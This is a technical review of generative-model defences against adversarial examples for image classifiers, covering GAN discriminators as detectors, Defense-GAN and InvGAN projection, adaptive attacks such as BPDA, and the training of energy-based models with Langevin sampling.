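A GAN's generator may leave out part of the clean data, which is called mode dropping or, in severe cases, mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues described how a generator can map too many latent codes to the same image if it trains for too long without updates to the discriminator. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, trace the problem to the generator's objective, which does not reward variety. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to produce only the single highest-scoring image, so the discriminator has to keep changing to prevent this.

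Mode dropping would affect the two possible detectors in opposite ways. If a CIFAR-10 generator produces no lorries, p_G is zero for a clean photograph of a lorry, so the best discriminator returns 1, its highest possible score. A detector that measures distance from the generator's range would flag the same photograph as an attack, because the generator produces nothing close to it.

The range can also include images nothing like the training data. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, trained generators on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, then searched for latent codes that reproduced images from outside those datasets. The search minimised the difference between G(z) and the target image, plus a penalty on codes whose entries differed from a random draw in mean, variance or higher moments. The outputs looked much like their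 targets. In every setting but one, all the codes passed statistical tests meant to distinguish them from ordinary codes, and in the remaining setting 99% passed.

Given these results, an image's closeness to the generator's range is only weak evidence that the image is clean. Longer codes make the problem worse. For a CIFAR-10 generator with Gaussian codes, the average squared error on foreign images fell from 0.0106 to 0.0037 when the code length rose from 100 numbers to 512. A longer code should also help the generator reproduce unusual clean photographs, so changing the code length probably can't improve the handling of either kind of image without worsening the handling of the other.

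### An unmodified discriminator as a detector

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) trained standard GANs on clean images from four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used the unmodified discriminators to score images altered by five attacks. On every dataset, attacked images tended to score lower than clean ones, and images from attacks that did more damage to the classifier tended to score even lower.

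The GAN is a model of clean data, since neither network saw an attack during training. The suggested threshold does use attacks, because the defender perturbs images with any convenient method and takes their average discriminator score as the cut-off. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the attacked images will score above it and pass. Santhanam and Grnarova mention that a different kind of average would move the cut-off towards the highest attacked score, but that would reject more clean images. Some clean CIFAR-10 photographs already scored low, apparently because they contained odd patches and artefacts.

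The paper shows the distributions of scores but gives no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so it's hard to tell how useful the detector would be. Santhanam and Grnarova also acknowledge that a discriminator can give high scores to regions where it has seen neither real nor generated points, as theirs did in a two-dimensional example. They argue that the detector can still work if attacked images don't fall in such regions, and their experiments support this for five attacks aimed at the classifier alone.

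An adaptive attacker would look for those regions. The discriminator is differentiable, so the attacker can reuse the joint attack that defeated PixelCNN, with log D(x) in place of the log-likelihood. Santhanam and Grnarova did not try this. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed detectors that used an extra neural network, so it would be surprising if this one withstood the attack.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the discriminator gave attacked images lower average scores than clean ones even early in training, when the GAN was still poor. Santhanam and Grnarova count this as a strength. But a discriminator trained only against a crude generator can't have learned much about the fine boundary of the clean data. It may simply have learned that noisy texture indicates a fake, in which case an attacker could evade it with smoother perturbations.

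The researchers also used the discriminator to help clean images. They searched for a latent code whose output was close to the input and also scored well:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − log D(G(z))

The constant σ sets how much a close match matters relative to a high score. On CIFAR-10, cleaning raised a classifier's accuracy under oblivious PGD from 6% to 53%, compared with 47% for *Defense-GAN* (2018), which uses only the generator. The main text doesn't give the attack budgets, so these figures aren't comparable with the benchmark results for adversarial training. On MNIST, cleaning restored accuracy to 81% under PGD but only 15% under the basic iterative method. This gap is surprising because *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the two attacks as differing only in where they start. Different attack settings may explain it.

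### Discriminators trained on attacks

Some defences use the structure of a GAN but train on attacked images. In APE-GAN, as Santhanam and Grnarova describe it, the generator learns to clean attacked images and the discriminator learns to tell real images from attacked ones. APE-GAN is therefore not a model of clean data alone.

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) presents a more carefully tested detector in this category, with one network for each class. The network for cats, for example, learns to return 1 for clean cat photographs and 0 for photographs of everything else after PGD has perturbed them to raise that network's score. The classifier first predicts a label for an image, and the network for that label then accepts or rejects the image.

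PGD takes the place of the generator here. It turns images of dogs and ships into fake cats, one at a time, whereas a GAN's generator makes fakes from random codes. PGD has a perturbation budget, so it can't turn every ship into a convincing cat. Yin and colleagues argue that this limit prevents the flat solution because the fakes never match the real cats, so the network always has something to distinguish and can retain information about where cats are common. The limit also ties the detector to a chosen norm and budget, as in adversarial training.

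Yin and colleagues trained class networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and attacked the first two directly. Under 500 steps of PGD, a random clean image of the right class scored higher than a random attacked image from another class 92% of the time for one network and 95% for the other. The figures were almost the same under 20 steps, so the longer attack helped little.

They also ran adaptive attacks on the full system. Their first combined objective got stuck on images near the classifier's decision boundary that the detector still firmly rejected. The most effective attack on the two-stage system was a second version, which pushed the image towards a wrong label until the classifier erred, then switched to raising the detector's score. A variant of the defence that used only the class networks, without the separate classifier, generally resisted attack better.

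Yin and colleagues compared detectors by setting the threshold to accept 95% of clean images and measuring how large perturbations had to be for every attack to pass. Attacks could still pass their detector, but they needed larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean length was 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the best detector that Carlini and Wagner had examined. On MNIST, it was 5.65, compared with 3.68.

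The paper describes this as a performance guarantee against attackers with a limited budget, which is too strong because PGD only approximates the worst perturbation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives reason for caution because it broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. For one defence, a group of networks that voted together, a larger step size and more iterations cut accuracy from 48% to 10% at a budget of 0.01, and a different kind of attack brought it to 0%. Yin and colleagues varied the step size and the number of iterations, which makes that mistake less likely. However, their main tests all used forms of PGD, and similar attacks tend to fail together.

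### When a discriminator becomes an energy

Adding one term to the Wasserstein objective can turn the critic into a real density estimate, up to a constant. Write E(x) for the energy and H(p_G) for the entropy of the generator's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Dai and Du give the objective as:

min over E, max over G: 𝔼[E(x)] − 𝔼[E(G(z))] + H(p_G)

As before, training lowers the energy of real images and raises that of generated ones, while the generator learns to produce low-energy images. The entropy term now also rewards variety in its output. Suppose only two images are possible, with energies 0 and 1. Without the entropy term, the generator would always produce the first. The term changes the optimum to producing each image with probability proportional to e⁻ᴱ, which is 73% for the first and 27% for the second. These are the probabilities that an energy-based model would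 assign.

The generator therefore learns to sample from the distribution the energy defines, and the objective matches that of maximum-likelihood training. If both networks are flexible enough, the final energy equals −log p_data(x) plus a constant. A defender could use this energy to compare how likely two inputs are, whereas an ordinary discriminator gives every input the same output at the end of training.

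But calculating the entropy requires the generator's density, which a GAN doesn't provide. Researchers have to estimate or bound the entropy, or use a generator with a known density. In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues also found that the generator could drop modes even when they fixed the energy at its true value. When the generator matches the energy poorly, the objective underestimates the real loss. Training can then lower the objective without lowering the real loss, and in another toy experiment this made the energy of the training data drift towards minus infinity.

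Che and colleagues propose another way to get an energy, using a GAN that has already finished training. The logit of a probability D is log(D / (1 − D)). For the best discriminator, the logit d(x) equals log p_data(x) − log p_G(x), so multiplying the generator's density by e raised to the logit recovers the data density:

p_data(x) = p_G(x) · exp(d(x))

With an imperfect discriminator, the product needs a normalising constant, which makes it an energy-based model. The generator's density is still unknown, but Che and colleagues avoid the need for it by working with latent codes. If p₀(z) is the distribution that the codes come from, the energy of a code is:

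E(z) = −log p₀(z) − d(G(z))

Both terms are easy to compute. Sampling low-energy codes produces better images than sampling codes at random, because the discriminator corrects some of the generator's mistakes. On CIFAR-10, this method raised an existing GAN's Inception Score, a common measure of image quality and variety, from 8.22 to 9.09 without further training.

This correction doesn't make the GAN a detector, because it can only reweight images that the generator already produces. If p_G is zero for lorries, multiplying it by any discriminator score still gives zero. When Che and colleagues tested the correction on a mixture of 25 Gaussian clusters, the share of high-quality samples rose from 70% to 98%, but the average number of clusters covered stayed at 24.8. They suggest adding noise to the generator's output, which partly solves the problem by helping with images slightly outside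 the generator's range.

The formula also scores latent codes, but a defender receives an image. To score a photograph, the defender would first have to find a code that reproduces it, and most photographs have no exact code.

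## Does projecting an input onto a GAN's outputs remove the perturbation?

Replacing an image with the nearest one a GAN can generate removes most perturbations if the attacker ignored the GAN when making them. It doesn't remove a perturbation that the generator can reproduce. With detailed photographs, it also removes much of the information needed to classify them.

### How Defense-GAN works

Few photographs have an exact latent code, but a defender can make do with the closest one. *Defense-GAN* presents a purifier of the same name, built on a Wasserstein GAN that has seen only clean images. For each input x, the purifier looks for the code that solves:

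minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖²

Researchers call this search inversion. It starts from R random codes, takes L steps of gradient descent from each, and keeps the code z* with the smallest error. The classifier then labels G(z*) instead of x. If the GAN has learned the clean data well, its generator should be able to produce a near-copy of a clean image but not the perturbation.

The error has many local minima, so a single search often ends at the wrong image. On MNIST, with 100 steps per start, increasing the number of random starts from one to twenty raised accuracy from 70.4% to 99.7% on clean digits and from 53.3% to 94.6% on attacked digits. The attacker could not see inside the system, so they trained a substitute classifier by querying the real one, then used the fast gradient sign method on the substitute with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

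Taking more steps keeps raising accuracy on clean digits, but it helps with attacked digits only up to a point. With ten starts, going from 25 steps to 1,600 raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 99.6%. Accuracy under attack rose from 79.6% to 93.3% at 400 steps, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600. *Defense-GAN* attributes the decline to the search reproducing parts of the perturbation when it runs long enough to fit fine detail. Stopping early is therefore part of the defence, and the paper concedes that the number of steps (L) and starts (R) may be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

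The search also takes time. At 50 steps, one start took 0.137 seconds per image on a single graphics processor, and twenty starts took 0.209 seconds because they can run in parallel. The steps must run one after another, so the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, L. The main tests used 200 steps and ten starts, which would take about 0.7 seconds per image.

### Results on digits and clothing

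In those tests, *Defense-GAN* gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the generator and the random starting codes. MNIST accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 98.9% across four classifiers and three attacks. Adversarial training did far worse, with accuracy falling to 1.0% in one case, but that baseline was trained only on one-step attacks. Training it on PGD would probably have made it much stronger.

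Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing. One-step attacks by a fully informed attacker lowered each classifier's accuracy by at most twelve points, but the attacker who knew nothing about the defence lowered it much more, as the figures for one of the classifiers show. Both attacks on that classifier used the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3, and the uninformed attacker tried two substitute networks.

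| Attacker | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, no defence | 99.7% | 93.4% |
| Knows the whole defence | 98.8% | 87.9% |
| Has only a substitute network | 93.1% and 91.4% | 58.6% and 47.9% |

Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, because an informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack. Athalye and colleagues list an informed attack doing worse than an uninformed one among the signs of obfuscated gradients. Another sign is that the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with no fixed limit on its size, fooled even the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time.

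*Defense-GAN* argues that the difficulty of passing gradients back through the search is an advantage. It reports that one classifier's accuracy under an informed attack rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200. But a 25-step search also reconstructs clean digits less well, so some of that gain comes from better reconstruction rather than resistance to attacks.

### The remaining error as a detector

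The defender can also use the search to detect attacks, with no extra computation. If clean images lie closer to the generator's range than attacked ones, the defender can reject any input for which ‖G(z*) − x‖² exceeds a threshold. *Defense-GAN* reports that detection worked best when the search used many steps and many starts. Small perturbations were hard to catch without a high rate of false alarms.

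The perturbations in most of these tests were large. A budget of 0.3 on each of MNIST's 784 pixels allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, compared with 1.74 for the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

In *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) tested Defense-GAN's detection on more datasets. On MNIST, with fast gradient sign perturbations of up to 0.3, the detector scored a random attacked digit as more suspicious than a random clean one 98.8% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it ranked the attacked image higher 65% of the time. This fell to 45%, slightly worse than guessing, when the attack used gradients from a copy of the projection step. A GAN that reproduces clean photographs badly has a large reconstruction error on all of them, and a small perturbation adds little to that error.

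### A linear generator

A simplified generator shows which perturbations survive projection. Suppose G(z) = Wz, where W is a fixed n × k matrix whose columns are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels and a typical code z has k = 100 numbers, so the range of G is a flat 100-dimensional slice through the 784-dimensional space of images.

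Inversion now has an exact solution, z* = Wᵀx, so no search is needed. The purified image is Px, where P = WWᵀ. If the clean image x lies in the range, projection leaves it unchanged. For an attacked image x + δ, the purifier returns:

P(x + δ) = x + Pδ

What matters is how much of δ remains in Pδ. If δ is random noise with variance σ² in every pixel, its expected squared length is nσ². Projection keeps only k of the n directions, so the expected squared length of Pδ is kσ². The noise therefore shrinks to about √(k/n) of its original length:

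√(100/784) = 10/28 ≈ 0.36

Projection removes nearly two-thirds of the noise's length without changing the clean image. But an attacker can choose δ = Wv for some v. Then Pδ = δ, so the whole perturbation reaches the classifier. The reconstruction error is zero, as it is for the clean image, so the detector misses the perturbation too.

Restricting attackers to the range does weaken their attacks. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about g · Pδ, which equals Pg · δ. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the attacker does best by pointing δ along Pg, which raises the loss by ε‖Pg‖, compared with ε‖g‖ without the purifier. If g pointed in a random direction, ‖Pg‖ would be 36% of ‖g‖, and the attacker would need a perturbation about 2.8 times as large for the same effect.

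A real classifier's gradient is probably not random with respect to the generator's range, because the classifier learned from differences between clean images and the generator learned to produce those differences. The more the gradient lies within the range, the less the purifier hinders the attacker.

A real generator is nonlinear, but near any one output it behaves much like a linear one. So the calculation should roughly hold for small perturbations, provided the search finds the nearest output.

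### Attacks that the generator can reproduce

Athalye and colleagues tested whether a real generator's range contains such attacks. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on MNIST, along with a classifier that reached 99.3% accuracy. The attack searches over latent codes instead of pixels:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the output close to the original digit. The second, weighted by c, is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. Each step needs the gradients of the generator and the classifier but not of the inversion, so the attack avoids the long search that hindered earlier attacks. After 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per digit, the attack succeeded on every image.

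The generator can produce the resulting digits exactly, so a perfect projector would return them unchanged and the classifier would mislabel them all. On average, they were 1.46 times as far from the originals as attacks on the undefended classifier were, with a Euclidean distance of about 2.1 instead of 1.45. This is well below the factor of 2.8 for a random gradient, as one would expect if the classifier relies on differences that the generator can produce.

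However, these images did not fool the actual Defense-GAN. Its search doesn't reliably recover the code that produced an image. It usually ends at a nearby output, and the small difference is often enough to undo the attack.

Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real system with BPDA, which reduced its accuracy to 55% using perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to about 4. PixelDefend's accuracy fell further, to 9%, but Defense-GAN was tested on MNIST, a much easier dataset than the one used for PixelDefend.

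### Protection from an imperfect search

Defense-GAN's measured accuracy of 55% under attack comes from mistakes in its search, not from what the GAN has learned about digits. If the search always found the GAN output nearest to the input, accuracy under the code-space attack would be 0%.

An attacker who knows the generator, the step size and the distribution of starting codes can run the same search and learn where it tends to end up. The search's mistakes are therefore predictable enough that a defender shouldn't rely on them, even if they make the real system harder to attack. The 55% is an upper bound from one attack with an approximate gradient, and a better approximation could well lower it. Using more computation for the search may also weaken this protection, because it brings the result closer to that of a perfect projector.

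InvGAN, proposed by Lin and colleagues, gives some evidence about what the search contributes. It adds an encoder, a network that predicts an image's latent code in a single pass. The encoder trains without any real data by learning to recover the random codes that the generator turned into images. Two further loss terms train it so that the image rebuilt from the predicted code resembles the original image and a discriminator classifies it as real. To project an input, InvGAN runs gradient descent from the predicted code instead of from random starts.

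On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, 200 refinement steps lowered the average squared error from 0.10 to 0.08 but left the classifier's accuracy at 59%. Lin and colleagues keep the steps because they protect against common attacks on the whole system. On this dataset, the refinement therefore helped the classifier mainly by making gradients harder to compute, and BPDA has broken that kind of protection elsewhere.

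Their own BPDA attack lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy to 79% on MNIST and 59% on Fashion-MNIST, while InvGAN's accuracy stayed at 87% and 71%. Athalye and colleagues had already lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55% on MNIST, so the newer attack may have been too weak to show how robust either system is.

For CIFAR-10 and faces, Lin and colleagues report no accuracy under BPDA because the attack produced intense, visible noise. They conclude that small perturbations have difficulty getting past InvGAN. They may be right, but BPDA usually treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. That is a poor approximation for a purifier that visibly changes its input, so inaccurate gradients may have misled the attack.

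More encouragingly, they also noticed that attacks on MNIST had to erase parts of the pen strokes to fool the classifier and InvGAN together. When the attack targeted the classifier alone, most of the perturbation fell on the background around the digit. Projection did not stop the attack, but it forced a change that matters more to which digit a person would see.

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, work on making the search more reliable. Their method explains an attacked image x′ as the sum of a generated image and a perturbation:

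minimise over z and c: ‖x′ − G(z) − Dc‖² + λ · h(c)

The columns of D are example perturbations, which the researchers compute on training images under several norms. The weights c determine how to combine them, and the penalty h favours combinations that use only a few groups of examples. The solution gives an estimate of the clean image and suggests which kind of attack produced x′. Because D contains attacks, the method uses more than a model of clean data.

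Thaker and colleagues prove that alternating between small updates of z and c converges quickly to the best solution, provided the gradient stays large enough whenever the solution is still far away. Earlier guarantees for inversion required a generator with random or nearly random weights. They conjecture that their weaker condition holds in practice and give examples of networks where it appears to hold.

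The guarantee covers the search, but it doesn't ensure that the best solution is the clean image. If the attacked image lies in the generator's range, G(z) can reproduce it exactly with c = 0, so the penalty is zero. A more reliable search would then be more likely to return the attacked image.

### Autoencoders and generators trained on attacks

MagNet, which came shortly before Defense-GAN, avoids the search. It passes each image through an autoencoder that moves it towards the clean data, and it can pick the autoencoder at random from a collection. In *Defense-GAN*'s tests, MagNet's accuracy on MNIST was 46% to 76% against attackers who had only a substitute network. Against fully informed attackers, its accuracy never exceeded 20%, and it was below 4% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

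MagNet's autoencoder has a usable gradient, and Athalye and colleagues observe that differentiating through the purifier and classifier together is often enough to defeat a smooth defence. Defense-GAN's large lead over MagNet may therefore come less from the GAN than from its search over the GAN's outputs, which kept the attacks from working properly.

Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues developed the robust manifold defence at about the same time as Defense-GAN, and its first stage is nearly identical. According to Athalye and colleagues, Ilyas's group also found that projection alone fails against an attack through latent codes. They then searched the generator's range for images that the classifier gets wrong and trained the classifier on them. This addresses the weakness directly, because even a perfect projector leaves these images unchanged. But the defender now has to run attacks during training,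 which is one of the things a model of clean data was meant to avoid. Athalye and colleagues did not test this extended version.

APE-GAN, whose generator also trains on attacked images, gives up the same advantage but needs no inversion at test time.

### Faithful copies and clean copies

In the linear example, a longer code helps the generator reproduce more clean images, but it also lets more noise through. Increasing k from 100 to 400 raises the fraction of random noise's length that remains after projection from 36% to 71%. With k = 784, the generator can reproduce any image, so projection leaves the input unchanged.

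The conflict hardly shows on MNIST, because handwritten digits vary in few ways, but it is obvious on photographs. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy with no attack and under a Carlini–Wagner attack on the classifier alone. Their face dataset was CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities.

| Dataset | No defence, clean | Defense-GAN, clean | Defense-GAN, attacked | InvGAN, clean | InvGAN, attacked |
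|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 81% | 80% | 88% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 44% | 44% | 66% | 58% |
| CelebA | 97% | 89% | 88% | 93% | 92% |

On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN completely removed the effect of the attack but also reduced the classifier's clean accuracy by more than half. Its accuracy under attack, 44%, matches that of the adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. However, Defense-GAN was tested here against an oblivious attack, while the adversarially trained network was attacked directly.

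A copy with low pixel error can still lose content that the classifier needs. When Lin and colleagues compared inversion methods on CIFAR-10 with a simpler generator, direct gradient descent had the lowest average squared error, at 0.03, but the classifier recognised only 44% of its copies. The encoder's copies had an error of 0.10, and the classifier recognised 59% of them. Descent matches colours and brightness even if the result no longer looks like any particular object. The encoder learned from generated pictures, and its training rewards copies that look realistic.

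The conflict remains with later GANs, although they produce far more convincing faces. StyleGAN2 feeds latent codes into the generator at many levels. On CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, a defender can use it to protect a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses. The classifier's accuracy against BPDA combined with EOT, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, depends heavily on the inversion method. Gradient descent alone gives 97.8% clean accuracy but only 10.8% under attack. An encoder followed by descent gives 99.4% and 26.4%, and an encoder alone gives 94.0% and 75.0%.

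The descent steps that make a copy more faithful also seem to restore the perturbation. This is even clearer with NVAE, a large autoencoder with many levels of latent codes. Its accuracy on the same task is 99.4% on clean inputs and 0% under the same attack.

The 75% for the encoder is probably too high. The encoder and generator are both differentiable, so an attacker could use their true gradients instead of BPDA. The encoder also changes the image more than the other methods do, so the identity function approximates it less well.

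Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, turn the loss of detail into the purpose of the method. They use StyleGAN2 and NVAE without training them further for the task. In both models, codes at the early levels mostly control the broad content of a picture and those at the later levels its fine detail. The purifier encodes the input, draws a fresh random code for every level, and mixes the two:

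zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) · zᵢ(encoded) + αᵢ · zᵢ(random)

A larger αᵢ replaces more of what the input contained at level i. The simplest setting raises α evenly from the first level to the last, so the purified image keeps the input's broad content but gets new detail. An attacker must then change the broad content with perturbations small enough to stay within the budget.

Serez and colleagues tested whether this ordering matters by trying 512 random settings of α on each of three tasks. Accuracy on attacked images tended to be higher when α increased with the level. The correlation was 0.61 for recognising 100 different people, but only 0.27 for telling men from women and 0.21 for sorting cars into four types. For the two simpler tasks, the relevant information seems to be in a few particular levels.

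StyleGAN2 with an encoder reproduces photographs imperfectly, so Serez and colleagues used it for the two tasks with few classes. For recognising people, they used NVAE, which reproduces images more exactly. On that task and on cars, they capped α at 0.7 because higher values greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. In the simpler tasks, a purified face or car can look very different from the original, which does no harm only because the label doesn't depend on most of the picture.

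The attacks were more demanding than in most earlier work on GAN purifiers because they had access to the purifier as well as the classifier and averaged gradients over up to 32 random runs. The researchers used the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and measured how often each succeeded within a given ℓ2 distance. On the gender task, all the purifiers performed similarly, and adversarial training did better than the purifiers until AutoAttack broke it. On the other two tasks, Serez and colleagues' purifier was competitive, but another purifier, ND-VAE, generally did best.

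ND-VAE is an autoencoder trained on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, so its lead is not evidence for learning from clean data alone. The comparison is also imprecise because each experiment used only 100 images. With a success rate near 50%, chance alone could shift the result by about ten points in either direction. None of the three tasks is a standard robustness benchmark, so these results can't be compared with the 74% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

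## How does an energy-based model learn which inputs are clean?

An energy-based model assigns an energy to every image, so a defender can score an input without searching for a latent code. Training is meant to give clean images low energy and all others high energy. But training corrects the energy only around the images it uses, which don't include adversarially perturbed photographs.

### Energy and probability

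Write U(x) for the energy that a neural network computes from an image x. The model then defines a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

The constant Z is the sum of exp(−U(x)) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating Z exactly would mean running the network on every possible image, which is infeasible even for images as small as CIFAR-10's.

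Comparing two images doesn't require Z, because it cancels:

p(a) / p(b) = exp(U(b) − U(a))

If image a has an energy of 10 and image b has an energy of 13, a is about 20 (e³) times as probable as b. Energies of 1,010 and 1,013 would give the same ratio, because adding a constant to every energy changes Z by a matching factor and leaves the density unchanged.

A defender can therefore set a detection threshold without knowing Z by ranking an input's energy among the energies of clean images, as with PixelCNN's scores.

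Without Z, though, the defender can't convert an energy into bits per dimension or reuse a threshold on a retrained model. They also can't compare energies from two models, such as one for cats and one for dogs. An image with an energy of 10 under the cat model and 13 under the dog model might still be more probable under the dog model.

Dai and Du describe noise contrastive estimation, one way to estimate the constant. The network learns to distinguish data from noise with a known density, and it learns log Z as an extra parameter. If the noise is too easy to recognise, the network succeeds without learning much about the data.

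### The training gradient

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the weights θ to make the training images as probable as possible. The loss for one image is −log p(x), which equals U(x) + log Z. Lowering the energy U(x) is not enough to reduce the loss, because the network could lower the energy of every image equally, and log Z would rise by the same amount.

The gradient of log Z looks as hard to compute as Z itself, but Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, show how to rewrite it as an average. Differentiating the logarithm and then the exponential gives:

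∇θ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ ∇θ exp(−U(x)) dx = −∫ p(x) ∇θU(x) dx

The last integral is the average of ∇θU(x) over images drawn from the model's own distribution. The gradient of the average loss is therefore:

𝔼_data[∇θU(x)] − 𝔼_model[∇θU(x)]

A step against this gradient lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. Suppose that only three images exist and that each has its own adjustable energy, starting at zero. One step of size 1 has this effect:

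| Image | Share of the data | Model probability before | Change in energy | Model probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | −0.17 | 39% |
| B | 40% | 33% | −0.07 | 35% |
| C | 10% | 33% | +0.23 | 26% |

The model produced image C too often, so training raised that image's energy. Once the model's probabilities match the data, the two averages cancel and the energies stop changing.

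### One update with Langevin sampling

A batch of training images gives an estimate of the first average. The second needs samples from the model, which usually come from Langevin sampling. It starts with some image and repeats this step:

x ← x − (τ²/2) · ∇ₓU(x) + τ · z

Here τ is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise for every pixel value. The gradient is now with respect to the image, so Z doesn't affect it. The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy, while the noise keeps it from settling in the nearest local minimum. With an unlimited number of very small steps, the images follow the model's distribution.

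Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. They keep a bank of sampled images, as many as there are training images, which begin as pure random noise. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of training photographs and add slight Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02.
2. Take a batch of images from the bank, run 100 Langevin steps on them with τ = 0.01, and put the results back.
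3. Compute the average energy of each batch, then change the weights to lower the first average and raise the second.

Because the bank keeps its images, later updates continue from where earlier ones stopped. Researchers call this persistent initialisation.

### Where training corrects the energy

An attacked photograph is not a training image and probably not a sample either. If its energy is too low, perfect sampling would eventually correct it, because a region with too much probability produces too many samples. But the number of samples from a region is proportional to its total probability, and the images an attacker could use may have so little in total that a sampler with a limited number of steps misses them all. Changing the weights for one sample also changes the energies of similar images, but this doesn't guarantee that an attacked photograph ends up with a higher energy than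 the clean one.

Hill and colleagues add noise to the training photographs, which probably makes adversarial perturbations harder to detect. Training lowers the energy of the noisy photographs, so the model learns to assign low energy to images with small random changes. Adversarial changes aren't random, but the noise is of the same order of magnitude as an 8/255 perturbation.

Contrastive divergence instead starts the sampler at the training photographs and runs it for a few steps, so that its samples come from the area where attacks lie. Song and Kingma warn that stopping the sampler so early biases the gradient, so the model may not capture the data faithfully.

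Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, found that if the sampler adds too little noise, a few steps from a photograph simply lower its energy, so the samples easily reach lower energies than the data. Training then weakens the gradients until every image has the same energy, which makes the model useless as a detector. They knew of nobody who had trained this kind of network with contrastive divergence, and they suggest this collapse may be why.

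### Short-run and long-run samples

Nijkamp and colleagues also found a defect in energy-based models that seemed to work. These models typically produced realistic images after about as many Langevin steps as they had used in training, often around 100. When the sampler ran much longer, the images became oversaturated and looked little like photographs, and their energies were far lower than those of the training data. As far as the researchers knew, every earlier model of this type had the same defect.

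Because of this defect, clean photographs don't have the lowest energies. A detector that uses an energy threshold would accept an oversaturated picture and score it as cleaner than any real photograph. An attacker can also use gradient descent to lower an image's energy, which improves its score while making it less natural.

This happens because training adjusts the strength of the gradient to the number of sampling steps. Suppose the sampler starts from random noise, adds little or no noise as it runs, and takes 100 steps per update. If a typical photograph is at a distance of 30 from the starting point, training makes the gradient just strong enough to move the image by about 0.3 per step. With 200 steps, the gradient becomes half as strong. In both cases, the image follows a nearly straight path and reaches something like a photograph just as the run ends.

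The model has then learned a path from noise to photographs rather than a probability density. The energy keeps falling past the end of that path, and training never raises it there because the sampler always stops before reaching that region.

The usual training statistics don't show this. Nijkamp and colleagues tracked the difference between the average energy of the data and that of the samples, which is zero for a perfect model with perfect sampling. In their experiments, it approached zero after only a few updates, even when the samples were far from the model's true distribution. It then oscillated around zero in both good and bad models.

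In a two-dimensional experiment, the true density is known, so the learned density can be compared with it directly. With too little noise, the short-run samples matched the true distribution, but the learned density was concentrated in a few sharp peaks. The learned density closely matched the true one when sampling used more noise and ran for 500 steps from saved samples.

The remedy is to add enough noise that the gradient has to balance it. Nijkamp and colleagues recommend a step size close to the data's standard deviation in the direction where the data vary least. For 32 × 32 images with pixel values from −1 to 1, this was about 0.015. They used 500 steps per update, starting from a bank of 10,000 saved images. Starting from random noise each time would have required about 20,000 steps.

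### Training in two phases

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected the result. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam also adapts the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients. Adam quickly gave realistic short-run samples, but Nijkamp and colleagues obtained realistic long-run samples only with SGD, and they don't explain why.

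Hill and colleagues train with Adam for the first 50,000 of 150,000 batches, at a learning rate of 0.0001, then switch to SGD at 0.00005. By the end of the first phase, short-run samples look realistic, but long-run samples do not. In the second phase, the short-run samples hardly change, while the long-run samples gradually come to resemble them. With 100 Langevin steps per update instead of 500, training takes about a fifth of the computation that Nijkamp and colleagues used.

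For comparison, they trained an identical network with Adam throughout. They then started both samplers from training photographs and used a common score called FID to measure how far the results drifted from real images. The score stayed fairly low over many steps for the two-phase model but rose quickly for the Adam-only model. The two-phase model still depends on the right amount of noise during sampling. Its long-run images became oversaturated with less noise than in training and grainy with more.

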